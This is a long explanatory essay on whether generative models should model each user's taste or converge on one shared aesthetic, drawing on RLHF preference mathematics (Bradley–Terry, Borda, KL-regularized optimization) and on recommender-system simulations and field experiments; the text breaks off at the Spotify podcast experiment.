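# Should generative models personalize taste or converge on a shared aesthetic?

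## The question and how variety is measured

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, pictures or music on request. Developers commonly tune them on human judgments by having many raters compare outputs, then merging their verdicts into one score as if they came from a single person. Critics argue that pooling preferences this way pushes stories, pictures and songs toward one style. The main alternative is to model each user's taste separately, but critics of that approach worry that people will end up getting only what they already like.

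Two people might use exactly the same words to ask an image generator for a portrait of a woman in a red coat. One loves high-fashion photography and the other likes minimalist drawings (an example of differing tastes from dbreunig's 2025 blog post, *the rise of opinionated models*), but neither mentions this in the request. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) treats this situation as normal. People don't spell out everything they like, so identical prompts can hide quite different wishes. A generator tuned on pooled preferences receives only the prompt, so it gives both people the kind of picture that raters as a group liked best.

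The blog post argues that a blend of two such tastes doesn't match either one closely enough to satisfy either person. That may well be right for these two, but if two people's tastes mostly overlap, the pooled model would give a fairly good guess at both with little effort. Whether to personalize therefore depends a lot on how much tastes differ, which is an empirical question.

### From base model to preference tuning

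Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on training language models, Lambert compares how two models continue "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a tuned model, named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

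Post-training is everything developers do to the model after the base stage. They start with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers and learns to answer requests. In preference tuning, the next step, raters see two outputs for one prompt and pick the better one. Raters compare outputs instead of writing them because, as Lambert notes, it is easier to judge which of two poems is better than to write a masterpiece. Developers often add more reinforcement learning at the end, for instance on problems whose answers a program can check.

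There are two common ways to use the raters' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two outputs' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other, under a formula from 1952 called the Bradley–Terry model:

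P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an output that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. The developer then tunes the generator to produce higher-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and tunes the generator directly on the comparisons.

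The formula doesn't include who made each comparison. If six raters in ten prefer the fashion photograph to the line drawing, the photograph scores about 0.4 points higher for everyone, including the four who preferred the drawing. A per-user reward model also takes some description of the person as input, so it can rank the same two pictures in opposite orders for different people.

Taste is also only one influence on the number. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length alongside it, plus the rater's culture and the layout of the screen used to compare outputs. A rater who picks an answer because it is accurate also votes for its tone, perhaps without caring about the tone.

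Image generators are trained in much the same sequence. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning), DPO, and then reinforcement learning against a set of reward models. The order helps locate the source of sameness, since a habit already present in the base model can't have come from the raters. Some developers of open language models publish a copy of the model after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) used such copies of the OLMo and Apertus models to follow the effects of post-training step by step.

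### Three kinds of variety

"It all looks the same" can be a complaint about one person's pictures or about everybody's. Within-person variety is how much the works one person receives or makes differ from each other. Between-person variety is how much one person's works differ from another's. Total variety is how much all the works differ when everyone's are pooled.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, a simulation study of recommender systems, put the first two into exact form. Place each work on a numerical scale and take each person's average. Between-person variety is the variance of those averages. Within-person variety is the variance of each person's works around that person's own average, averaged over people. If distance means squared distance and everyone has the same number of works, the pieces add up exactly:

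total variance = average within-person variance + variance of the personal averages

A work's difference from the overall average is its difference from its owner's average plus the difference between the owner's average and the overall average. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which cancels when added up over all works because the differences between each owner's works and that owner's average sum to zero.

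Suppose a style scale runs from 0 (bare line drawing) to 10 (glossy photograph), and two people receive two pictures each.

| System | Person A | Person B | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow shared default | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Personalization | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Diverse default | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Under the narrow default, both people's pictures average 5 and each picture is one step from that average, so the variance within each person is 1 and the variance between them is 0. Personalization moves the two averages to 2 and 8, each three steps from the middle, so the variance between people is 3 squared, or 9. The diverse default, which gives every user the same wide range of outputs, also has a variance of 9, but all of it is within each person's pair of pictures.

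Personalization and the diverse default are therefore equally varied in total, but they differ in how much variety each person sees. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) borrows ecologists' example of two forests with the same fifty species. In one forest every small plot contains all fifty, while in the other each plot contains a single species that varies from plot to plot. A species count over the whole forest gives the same result for both.

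Studies that seem to contradict each other may have measured different kinds of variety. Anwar and colleagues found an example in research on recommenders. Two earlier studies had concluded that personalized recommendations make users more alike while widening what each one sees, and had interpreted this as a direct trade-off. They measured alikeness as, roughly, within-person variety divided by between-person variety. If a recommender widens everyone's range but leaves everyone's average unchanged, this ratio rises because people's ranges overlap more. The result then counts as homogenization, even though total variety has also increased.

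The replacement measures also need care, because neither is much use without the other. Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as between-person variety divided by within-person variety. In the table, that ratio is zero for both the dull and the varied shared defaults, and infinite for personalization. Their index of homogeneity is the same for personalization and the varied default.

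The term "aggregate diversity" adds to the confusion. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) uses it mainly to mean how much of a catalog a system recommends across all its users. A system that recommends the same very mixed set to everybody has high individual diversity and could have large total variance, but it need not have high aggregate diversity in this sense.

This doesn't settle which placement is better, and the answer may depend on the task. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on variation in model outputs, Dhingra (2026) argues that in open-ended conversation, outputs should differ between users but stay consistent for each user, which is the personalization row. For brainstorming and creative writing, Dhingra argues that each person's own results should also vary.

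### Measuring real stories and pictures

To compare stories numerically, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each work into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Works with similar content tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

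For vectors of length one, 1 minus the cosine is exactly half the squared distance between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, have a cosine of 0.8 and a squared distance of 0.4. The variance identity therefore applies to embeddings compared by cosine, so their variance can be split into variance within groups and variance between groups, and the groups need not be people. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 language models write metaphors on 12 topics and treated each model as a group. Total variance averaged 0.341, of which 0.191 lay within single models. The remaining 0.150 came from differences between the models' typical answers.

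Raw cosine similarity is hard to interpret, though. In the same study, answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had medians of 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.7 can therefore mean only that two texts answer the same question in the same language at about the same length, even though it sounds like near-duplication. All the answers came from models, so any style that models share also contributes to these figures. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model sort the answers by idea, then checked how well cosine predicted whether two answers shared one. For the median prompt, a pair with the same idea had a higher cosine than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cosine is therefore useful across thousands of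 pairs but is weak evidence about any single pair.

Some researchers measure variety by asking whether a user would find two answers meaningfully different for the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) calls such differences functional diversity and warns that word overlap and embedding distance can miss them.

When works have been sorted into kinds, the effective number of options is a more readable measure of variety. It equals e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy and p is the share of works in each kind. If a model writes ten story openings, eight with a storm, one with a letter and one with a funeral, the entropy is 0.64 and the effective number is 1.9. The openings are about as varied as if there were two equally common kinds. If all three kinds were equally common, the effective number would be 3.

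Different distributions can give the same figure. A value near 2 can come from two equally common kinds or, as here, from one common kind and a few rare ones, so Schaeffer and colleagues read it together with the share of the most common kind. The figure also depends on who defines the categories, since finer ones give larger numbers.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) measures variety without sorting works into types. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of works and takes the table's eigenvalues, which record how the works spread over independent directions. It then scales the eigenvalues to sum to 1 and puts them into the entropy formula in place of the shares. A set of identical works scores 1, and n works with nothing in common score n. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measured 73 websites that people had built by describing them to an AI coding tool. The effective number was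 8.0 when the sites were sorted into design types and 12.0 with a Vendi score that gives extra weight to common patterns, so results are comparable only when the method is the same.

### Four positions and three causes

People who want one shared aesthetic would tune a single model toward what raters like on the whole, an approach that Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe and oppose in *Position*. Advocates of personalization would have the system learn each user's taste and adjust its outputs to match. A third camp wants many models, each with a strong taste of its own. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, for example, is advertised as "opinionated". Supporters of a diverse default would show everyone the same wide range and let people choose. The image company Krea has a related aim: it wants its Krea 2 models to span many aesthetics instead of returning one polished look.

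Work on whose values a model should reflect has similar categories. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model steerable if it can faithfully take on a given perspective, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as a form of this steerability. The roadmap's "distributional" pluralism, in which a model's spread of answers matches that of a population, is close to a diverse default but not identical, because if the population has narrow tastes, the model's answers will be narrow too. The camp that favors many opinionated models has no fixed row in the table above, since the result resembles personalization if people settle on different favorites but is a narrow default if everyone chooses the same model.

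Which remedy makes sense depends on why outputs are alike in the first place, and there are three candidates.

One is pooling, the merging of many people's preferences into one score.

Maximizing any score, no matter whose, can also narrow output, because a system that always returns the top-scoring answer never returns the runner-up. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a theoretical study of chatbots that can query their users, shows that if a chatbot knows little about each user and always gives the best answer for what it knows, its answers vary little across users.

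The last is habit learned in pretraining. Language models' most common metaphor for time is a river, which Schaeffer and colleagues point out is among the oldest human metaphors, going back to Heraclitus. The models may have collapsed onto it, or they may be reproducing what people wrote. Pretraining is unlikely to be the only cause, since *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that base models gave more varied answers about climate change than their post-trained versions did. But that comparison cannot separate the effects of pooling, maximizing, and instruction tuning.

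Personalization addresses only pooling. A generator strongly optimized for one person's score will still give that person 2 and 2, and it will keep the base model's tendencies.

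## What the mathematics of pooled preferences predicts

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns score gaps into chances of being preferred, assumes that all raters share a single score for each output. It therefore treats any disagreement between raters as noise around a common judgment, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to model training. Suppose picture A beats picture B in 60% of comparisons. Every rater might mildly prefer A and pick it six times out of ten, or six raters in ten might love A while the other four hate it. The fitted scores are the same in both cases.

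The assumption seems weakest for requests with many good answers, which includes most creative work. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would split between the two answers in each of 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. This is suggestive at best, because only 44 of the pairs had one correct answer and the annotators were guessing at other people's opinions.

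### Three pictures and two groups

Take three pictures and two groups of people who value them differently.

| Picture | Group 1 (60% of people) | Group 2 (40%) | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A developer who could see these values and wanted the highest average would give everyone C, although it is nobody's favorite. But raters only report choices, so the outcome depends on how they choose.

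Suppose each rater chooses noisily, following the logistic formula with their group's values. Someone in group 1 picks A over C 73% of the time, and someone in group 2 does so 12% of the time. Weighted by group size, these rates mean C beats A in 51% of comparisons. C also beats B in 64%, so it ranks first again.

Now suppose raters always pick the picture they value more. Group 1 outvotes group 2 every time, and A beats both B and C by 60 to 40.

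So the same tastes can produce a compromise or the majority's favorite. Doubling every value in the formula, which makes raters steadier but not perfectly consistent and leaves everyone's ranking unchanged, is enough to put A first. A bland compromise, which the image company Krea reports from practice, is a different failure from a look that most people love and a minority dislikes, though complaints about AI pictures often confuse the two.

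The consistent raters also violate the shared-score assumption in a way a developer could detect. A beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, and C beats B at the same odds. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so A should beat B at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, but it wins only 60%.

### Why pooled comparisons give a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with a statement close to the modern one.

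The proof is short. Fitting adjusts every score until no small change improves the match to the data. For each output y, that happens when

sum over the other outputs z of [predicted chance that y beats z − observed share in which y beats z] = 0

An output's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda count. Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate against everything else, so an output with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. In the example, noisy raters give Borda counts of 0.57 for C, 0.54 for A and 0.39 for B. Consistent raters give 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B.

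The compromise can win even when raters are perfectly consistent, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Option X is worth 10 for 60% of people and nothing for the rest. Option Y is worth 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and option Z is worth 2 for everyone. X has by far the highest mean value, and it beats each rival 60 to 40. But Y beats Z 90 to 10, which lifts Y's average win rate to 0.65, compared with 0.6 for X. The reward model ranks Y first because of its large margin over Z, an option few people wanted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging of this kind can dilute a style that a large subgroup strongly prefers.

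The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can be set freely for each output, and raters who see all pairs equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer collected, so relaxing the last assumption can change the winner. For example, if the consistent raters never see A next to C, the two pictures tie because each beats B 60 to 40, even though A would have beaten C in a direct comparison.

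Near-copies can also change which output wins. Adding one near-copy of X, which raters choose over X half the time, makes X tie with Y, and adding two makes X win. Halpern and colleagues consider this a realistic problem because generators tend to produce many small variations on a few styles. The number of variants of a style can affect its score, whatever raters think of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions, although someone still has to decide which outputs count as close.

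Some developers replace the raters' split with the majority's choice before fitting. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win and puts X first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result, that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. Whether pooling favors bland output therefore depends partly on how many raters label each comparison and whether their split is kept, details that developers rarely publish.

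Raters can also manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the consistent members of group 2 pretend to prefer C to B. C now beats B every time, its average win rate rises to 0.7, and it overtakes A. Group 2 gets a picture worth 2 to them instead of one worth 0. They would have no reason to misreport their preferences if the reward model served only them.

No analysis of the same votes can reliably recover the mean values. If group 1 valued A at 30 instead of 3, its consistent members would vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal which option has the higher average value. The developer needs some measure of how strongly raters prefer one option to another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time raters take to decide. Halpern and colleagues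 report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough under some assumptions about how people's tastes vary.

A different voting rule wouldn't necessarily make output more varied. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix can beat by majority, instead of giving each output a single score. If majority preferences are consistent, one output, A, beats every other, so the best mix is A alone. The method varies its output when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

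### What maximizing does to the scores

A ranking doesn't narrow anything by itself, because a generator could still produce its second and third choices often. How often it does depends on the next step, in which the developer tunes the generator toward high scores with a penalty for leaving the reference model (usually the model as it stood after instruction tuning). Write q(y) for the reference model's probability of output y, p(y) for the tuned model's, and r(y) for the reward. Tuning tries to maximize

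Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

To find the best p, imagine shifting a sliver of probability from one output to another. At the optimum no such shift can help, so the gain from a little more probability must be the same for every output:

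r(y) − β [ln(p(y) / q(y)) + 1] = constant

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) is proportional to q(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. Physicists call the result the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that it is the only optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built DPO on this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), so DPO has the same target as RLHF with a separate reward model.

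If the reward is the mean value and the reference model produces the three pictures equally often, the tuned generator with β = 1 produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.36, 0.20 and 0.44. With β = 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.12, under 0.001 and 0.88. C's mean is only 0.2 points higher than A's, but dividing that gap by 0.1 turns it into 2, so the generator produces C about e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as A.

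Scores fitted to actual votes lie closer together than the mean values, because disagreement pulls win rates toward 50%. With noisy raters, C leads A by only 0.10, so at β = 0.1 the generator produces C about 73% of the time and A about 27%. With consistent raters, it produces A about 93% of the time, even though only 60% of people prefer A.

If there are only two outputs, the reference model gives both equal probability, and a share s of raters prefers one, then the tuned model produces that one with odds of (s / (1 − s))^(1/β). At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates that at β = 0.1 an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%, and puts the usual range of β for language models at 0.01 to 0.1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used 0.01 for generating images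 from text and 0.02 for editing images. These values are only loosely comparable, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as protecting variety, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximizing expected reward, which the penalty opposes. The formula supports the last account, because with no penalty the generator would put all its probability on the top-scoring output. But Slocum and colleagues have a point about the design, because β controls both how varied the output is and how closely it follows the reference model.

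They propose separate settings for the two. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this gave more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual method of adding randomness word by word. Quality still fell when they pushed variety far enough.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue most directly against maximizing in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With the weak penalties in common use, the ideal solution is itself concentrated on very few outputs, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. Real training can end with more or less variety than the ideal solution. A developer who stops early may keep more, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, a weak penalty (a small β) can drive it toward ever fewer outputs.

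Sharpening can help when raters disagree by mistake. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may have been random error. Giving everyone the majority choice in a 60–40 split corrects the errors if the split comes from lapses of attention, but overrides the preferences of 40% of people if it comes from taste.

The formula also implies that some habits from pretraining survive tuning. When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential terms cancel and their relative frequency stays the same as in the reference model, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. Suppose someone likes ink drawings and watercolors equally, and the reference model makes watercolors nine times as often. The tuned model will keep that ratio for any β, even with a perfect model of that person's taste. GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this by raising the reward of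 good outputs that the reference model rarely produces.

### Giving each group its own reward

Now suppose the developer fits one reward to group 1 and another to group 2. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyze both this kind of grouping and fully individual rewards in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their main worry about individual rewards is that each person provides few comparisons, so a reward fitted to them will be noisy, though a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons will be wrong for many people. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the developer knows each group's values exactly.

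If the generator always returns the top-scoring picture, everyone gets C, worth 2, under the pooled mean. Under separate rewards, group 1 gets picture A and group 2 gets picture B, each worth 3 to the people who get it. The effective number of pictures across the population rises from 1 to about 1.96, but each person still sees the same picture every time.

With a penalty, the result depends on β:

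| Reward used | β | Effective number, one person | Effective number, everyone | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 1 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.77 |
| Pooled mean | 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.98 |
| Pooled mean | near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Own group's | 1 | 2.04 | 2.93 | 2.64 |
| Own group's | 0.1 or lower | 1.00 | 1.96 | 3.00 |

Pooling preferences reduces the value people get. No pooled generator in the table gets above 2, and both groups do better with their own reward at any given β. Personalization removes this loss, but maximizing reward more strongly, by lowering β, still narrows the range that one person sees, whoever supplied the reward.

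Personalization can even make the narrowing worse for the individual. At β = 0.1, the pooled generator shows each person an effective 1.44 pictures, while the personalized one shows them 1.00. Averaging across groups compresses the rewards into a range from 1.2 to 2.0, whereas one group's own rewards run from 0 to 3. At the same β, wider gaps between rewards concentrate the generator's output on fewer pictures.

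A developer who personalizes could respond by raising β. The personalized generator at β = 1 gives each person more variety than the pooled one at β = 0.1 (2.04 against 1.44) and higher value (2.64 against 1.98). So personalization doesn't have to limit anyone to a single picture. But at β = 1, about 26% of what group 1 sees is C, its second choice, and 3.5% is B, which is worth nothing to it.

The diverse default does surprisingly badly here if it chooses pictures at random. Showing everyone A 60% of the time and B 40% yields an average value of 1.56, less than showing everyone C, because people often get the picture they dislike. If the system shows A and B side by side and people take the one they want, everybody gets 3 and no one has to model their taste. Halpern and colleagues list both random mixing and a slate of options among the ways to serve people who disagree. The slate does much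 better in this example, but the example assumes that looking through options takes no effort. With thousands of styles instead of three pictures, it would take a lot.

### What the model leaves out

The values in the table are fixed, but real preferences drift during and after labeling, as Lambert notes, and they shift with context and with how the question is asked. A reward fitted to last year's choices, pooled or personal, may reflect a taste the person no longer has. The example also assumes that choices show accurately what people value, so it leaves out biases that raters share, such as a liking for familiar text.

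The example also assumes that nobody gets bored, so picture A is worth 3 to group 1 on the hundredth viewing as on the first. Suppose instead that A is worth only 1 when it directly follows another A, while C always stays at 2. A generator that returns A every time then averages about 1 per picture, and one that alternates A and C averages 2.5. The narrowness comes partly from scoring each output alone, since maximizing the value of the whole sequence would produce variety without a special rule for it.

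The other omission is the value of having seen the same thing as other people. Suppose a picture gains value in proportion to the share of people who see it, up to b points if everyone does. Giving everyone C is then worth 2 + b. Under personalization, group 1 gets 3 + 0.6b and group 2 gets 3 + 0.4b, for an average of 3 + 0.52b. The shared picture is better on average once b passes about 2.1, so sharing C with everyone would have to be worth about as much as C itself. Group 2 would prefer the shared picture sooner, from about 1.7, because its members have fewer people to talk to about B.

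## Recommender systems: simulations and field experiments

In the three-picture example, everyone's tastes were fixed and the developer knew them perfectly. Real developers have to learn tastes from people's choices, and what they show people influences those choices. Generators that model individual taste are recent, but music services, shops and video sites have personalized for years. Their recommender systems, which pick existing works to show each person, provide the closest evidence on how personalization affects variety.

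One claim to test comes from Lauren Leek's August 2026 essay *Temperature Zero for Culture*, which argues that more personalization produces more sameness. (Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one.) Personalization gives different people different things, but it could still produce sameness if recommenders learn from choices they have already influenced.

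### The feedback loop

Suppose someone plays the second song on a music app's list. The company records the play as a sign of taste, retrains its recommender on that play and millions of others, and uses the new version to build tomorrow's list. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) point out that it is hard to tell from such data whether people wanted a song or played it because the app recommended it.

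The loop could reduce variety in two ways. If the recommender infers from a few plays that someone likes jazz, it shows them more jazz. They play some of it, which makes the inference look more accurate than it was and reduces the variety in their own listening. A few early plays might also push one song up many people's lists, where it collects still more plays and makes different people's listening more alike.

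Companies rarely let outsiders watch this happen over years, so most research on the loop uses simulated users.

### A simulation and a disputed measure

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ten new works appearing at every step. Each user's fixed preferences over 20 attributes determined how much they would enjoy each work. Users could judge most of a work's value in advance, but they favored works near the top of the list. Tenth place carried about 16% of the weight of first place, so a user would pick the tenth work over the first only if they expected to like it about six times as much. At each step, every user chose one work they had not chosen before.

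The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders. One showed everyone the most popular works, one matched works' attributes to each user's past choices, and one relied on the choices of a user's friends. The fourth used matrix factorization, which estimates each user's tastes from patterns in everyone's choices. For comparison, they added a recommender that ordered works at random and an "ideal" one that ordered them by how much each user would enjoy them.

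They measured sameness in three steps:

1. Pair each user with the person whose profile in the recommender is most similar. The recommender learns these profiles, so the pairs can change every time the researchers retrain it.
2. Divide the number of works that both people have chosen by the number that at least one of them has chosen. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 0 for people with nothing in common and 1 for people with identical histories.
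3. Compare the result with the Jaccard index that the same two people would have under the ideal recommender.

If the first figure is higher, the recommender has made people more alike than their tastes justify. When the researchers trained each recommender only once, pairs became slightly too alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, every recommender except the random one pushed pairs above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who got the least enjoyment relative to the ideal were generally those whose choices had converged most.

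Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, tried to reproduce this but at first misread step 1, pairing users by their true preferences, which never change, instead of by the recommender's profiles of them. The two versions differ by one line of code but lead to opposite conclusions. When users were paired by true preferences, matrix factorization and attribute matching made them less alike than the ideal recommender did.

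A small, deliberately extreme example shows how this can happen. Four people each choose three works from a catalog of eight:

| Person | True taste | Choices under the ideal recommender | Choices under a trained recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Folk | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Ben | Folk | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 6, 7 |
| Cleo | Techno | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Dan | Techno | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 6, 8 |

The trained recommender has learned from these choices that Ana resembles Cleo and that Ben resembles Dan. Each pair shares two works out of four, for a Jaccard index of 0.5. Under the ideal recommender the same pairs would share no works, so by Chaney and colleagues' definition the trained recommender has made people more alike. But if people are paired by true taste, Ana with Ben and Cleo with Dan, the pairs share no works under the trained recommender and all their works under the ideal one, so the same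 choices count as making people less alike.

Both definitions are reasonable, as Winecoff and colleagues say, but neither quite addresses the worry about culture as a whole. The first concerns whether people the system groups together become too alike. But a recommender that builds profiles from choices will tend to pair people whose choices already overlap, which biases the comparison toward finding sameness. The second concerns whether like-minded people still find the same works. If they don't, the recommender may simply be working poorly.

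Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids the dispute and comes closer to measuring variety between people. All four ordinary recommenders still made users more alike than the ideal one, which served individual taste perfectly. The popularity list, which ignored individual taste, had the largest effect, followed by matrix factorization and friends' choices, and then attribute matching. This is evidence that the loop can make people more alike, but it fits poorly with the claim that personalization is to blame.

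Other simulations are hard to combine with this one because they measure different things. Winecoff and colleagues compare four studies of filter bubbles and find that some track how each user's choices change over time, while others compare users or groups of users. In one of the four, by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar (2020), users differ in how much risk they will take on unfamiliar items. Each user's choices narrowed without recommendations. Recommendations prevented this narrowing but made users more alike.

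### Two ways to read the same simulation

Later simulations start from real purchase records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon histories of 2,191 people, covering 1,561 product categories, to simulate two more years of shopping. For each purchase, a simulated shopper followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers retrained the recommender every month. They ran the simulation with adoption rates from 0 to 100% and compared the shoppers at the end.

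Higher adoption went with more individual variety and, for most recommenders, less collective variety. The size of the effect depended heavily on the algorithm. With LightGCN, purchases became concentrated in the 20 most popular categories, and the average overlap between two shoppers rose by as much as 110%. With NeuMF, the most accurate system in the test, overlap fell by up to 33% and collective variety was about the same as it would have been without recommendations.

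The researchers measured "individual variety" with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person's purchases are spread evenly over the products they buy and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one product. The calculation leaves out products the person has never bought. Someone who bought coffee five times and batteries five times has a Gini of 0, the most varied score possible. Someone who bought coffee ten times and ten other products once each has a Gini of 0.41 and counts as less varied, despite having bought eleven products instead of two. So a lower Gini can mean that people explored more products, or only that they spread their purchases more evenly over familiar ones.

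The following year, the same group revised its reading of the individual result in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026). Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues ran eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening histories from the music site Last.fm, and again compared adoption rates at the end of two simulated years. On Last.fm, individual variety was clearly higher at higher adoption rates, while on Amazon the effect was mild and varied by recommender. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the shoppers and listeners month by month, individual variety fell steadily for every recommender and at every adoption rate.

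Made-up Gini coefficients show how both findings can be true:

| Adoption rate | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In each column, people who follow recommendations more have a lower Gini, so they are more varied than they would have been with a weaker recommender. The Gini rises over time along each row, so everyone becomes less varied than they used to be.

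Barlacchi and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the gain in individual variety "illusory" because it doesn't stop the decline. Measuring a recommender's effect requires a comparison with people who don't use it, which their simulations provide by varying the adoption rate. Individual variety declined even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so recommendations didn't cause that decline. One likely cause is the simulated people's own habits, because when they choose for themselves, 40% of their options come from the things they already buy or play most.

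The measure may also add to the decline, because the researchers define it over a person's consumption history, which grows every month. The earlier coffee drinker has a fixed habit of buying coffee half the time. After two purchases, one coffee and one other product, the Gini is 0. After twenty it is 0.41, although the habit hasn't changed. Counting each month's purchases separately would avoid this problem.

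The collective results are easier to interpret, and they differ between the two datasets. On Amazon, moving from no adoption to full adoption more than doubled the overlap between shoppers for three of the eight recommenders. With one of them, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined rose from 0.71 to 0.95, so a few products took most of the sales. On Last.fm, overlap between listeners rose by at most 15% and fell slightly under one recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to sparser data, as Last.fm has 9,254 artists for 366 listeners. But music is more a matter of taste than household shopping, so the weaker effect on Last.fm probably deserves more weight.

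### The Spotify podcast experiment

Simulated users do whatever their programmers assumed, so experiments on real people are better evidence. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant one, which ran on the streaming service Spotify from April 18 to May 2, 2019. The experiment compared personalization with a form of pooling, which is nearly the comparison this debate needs.

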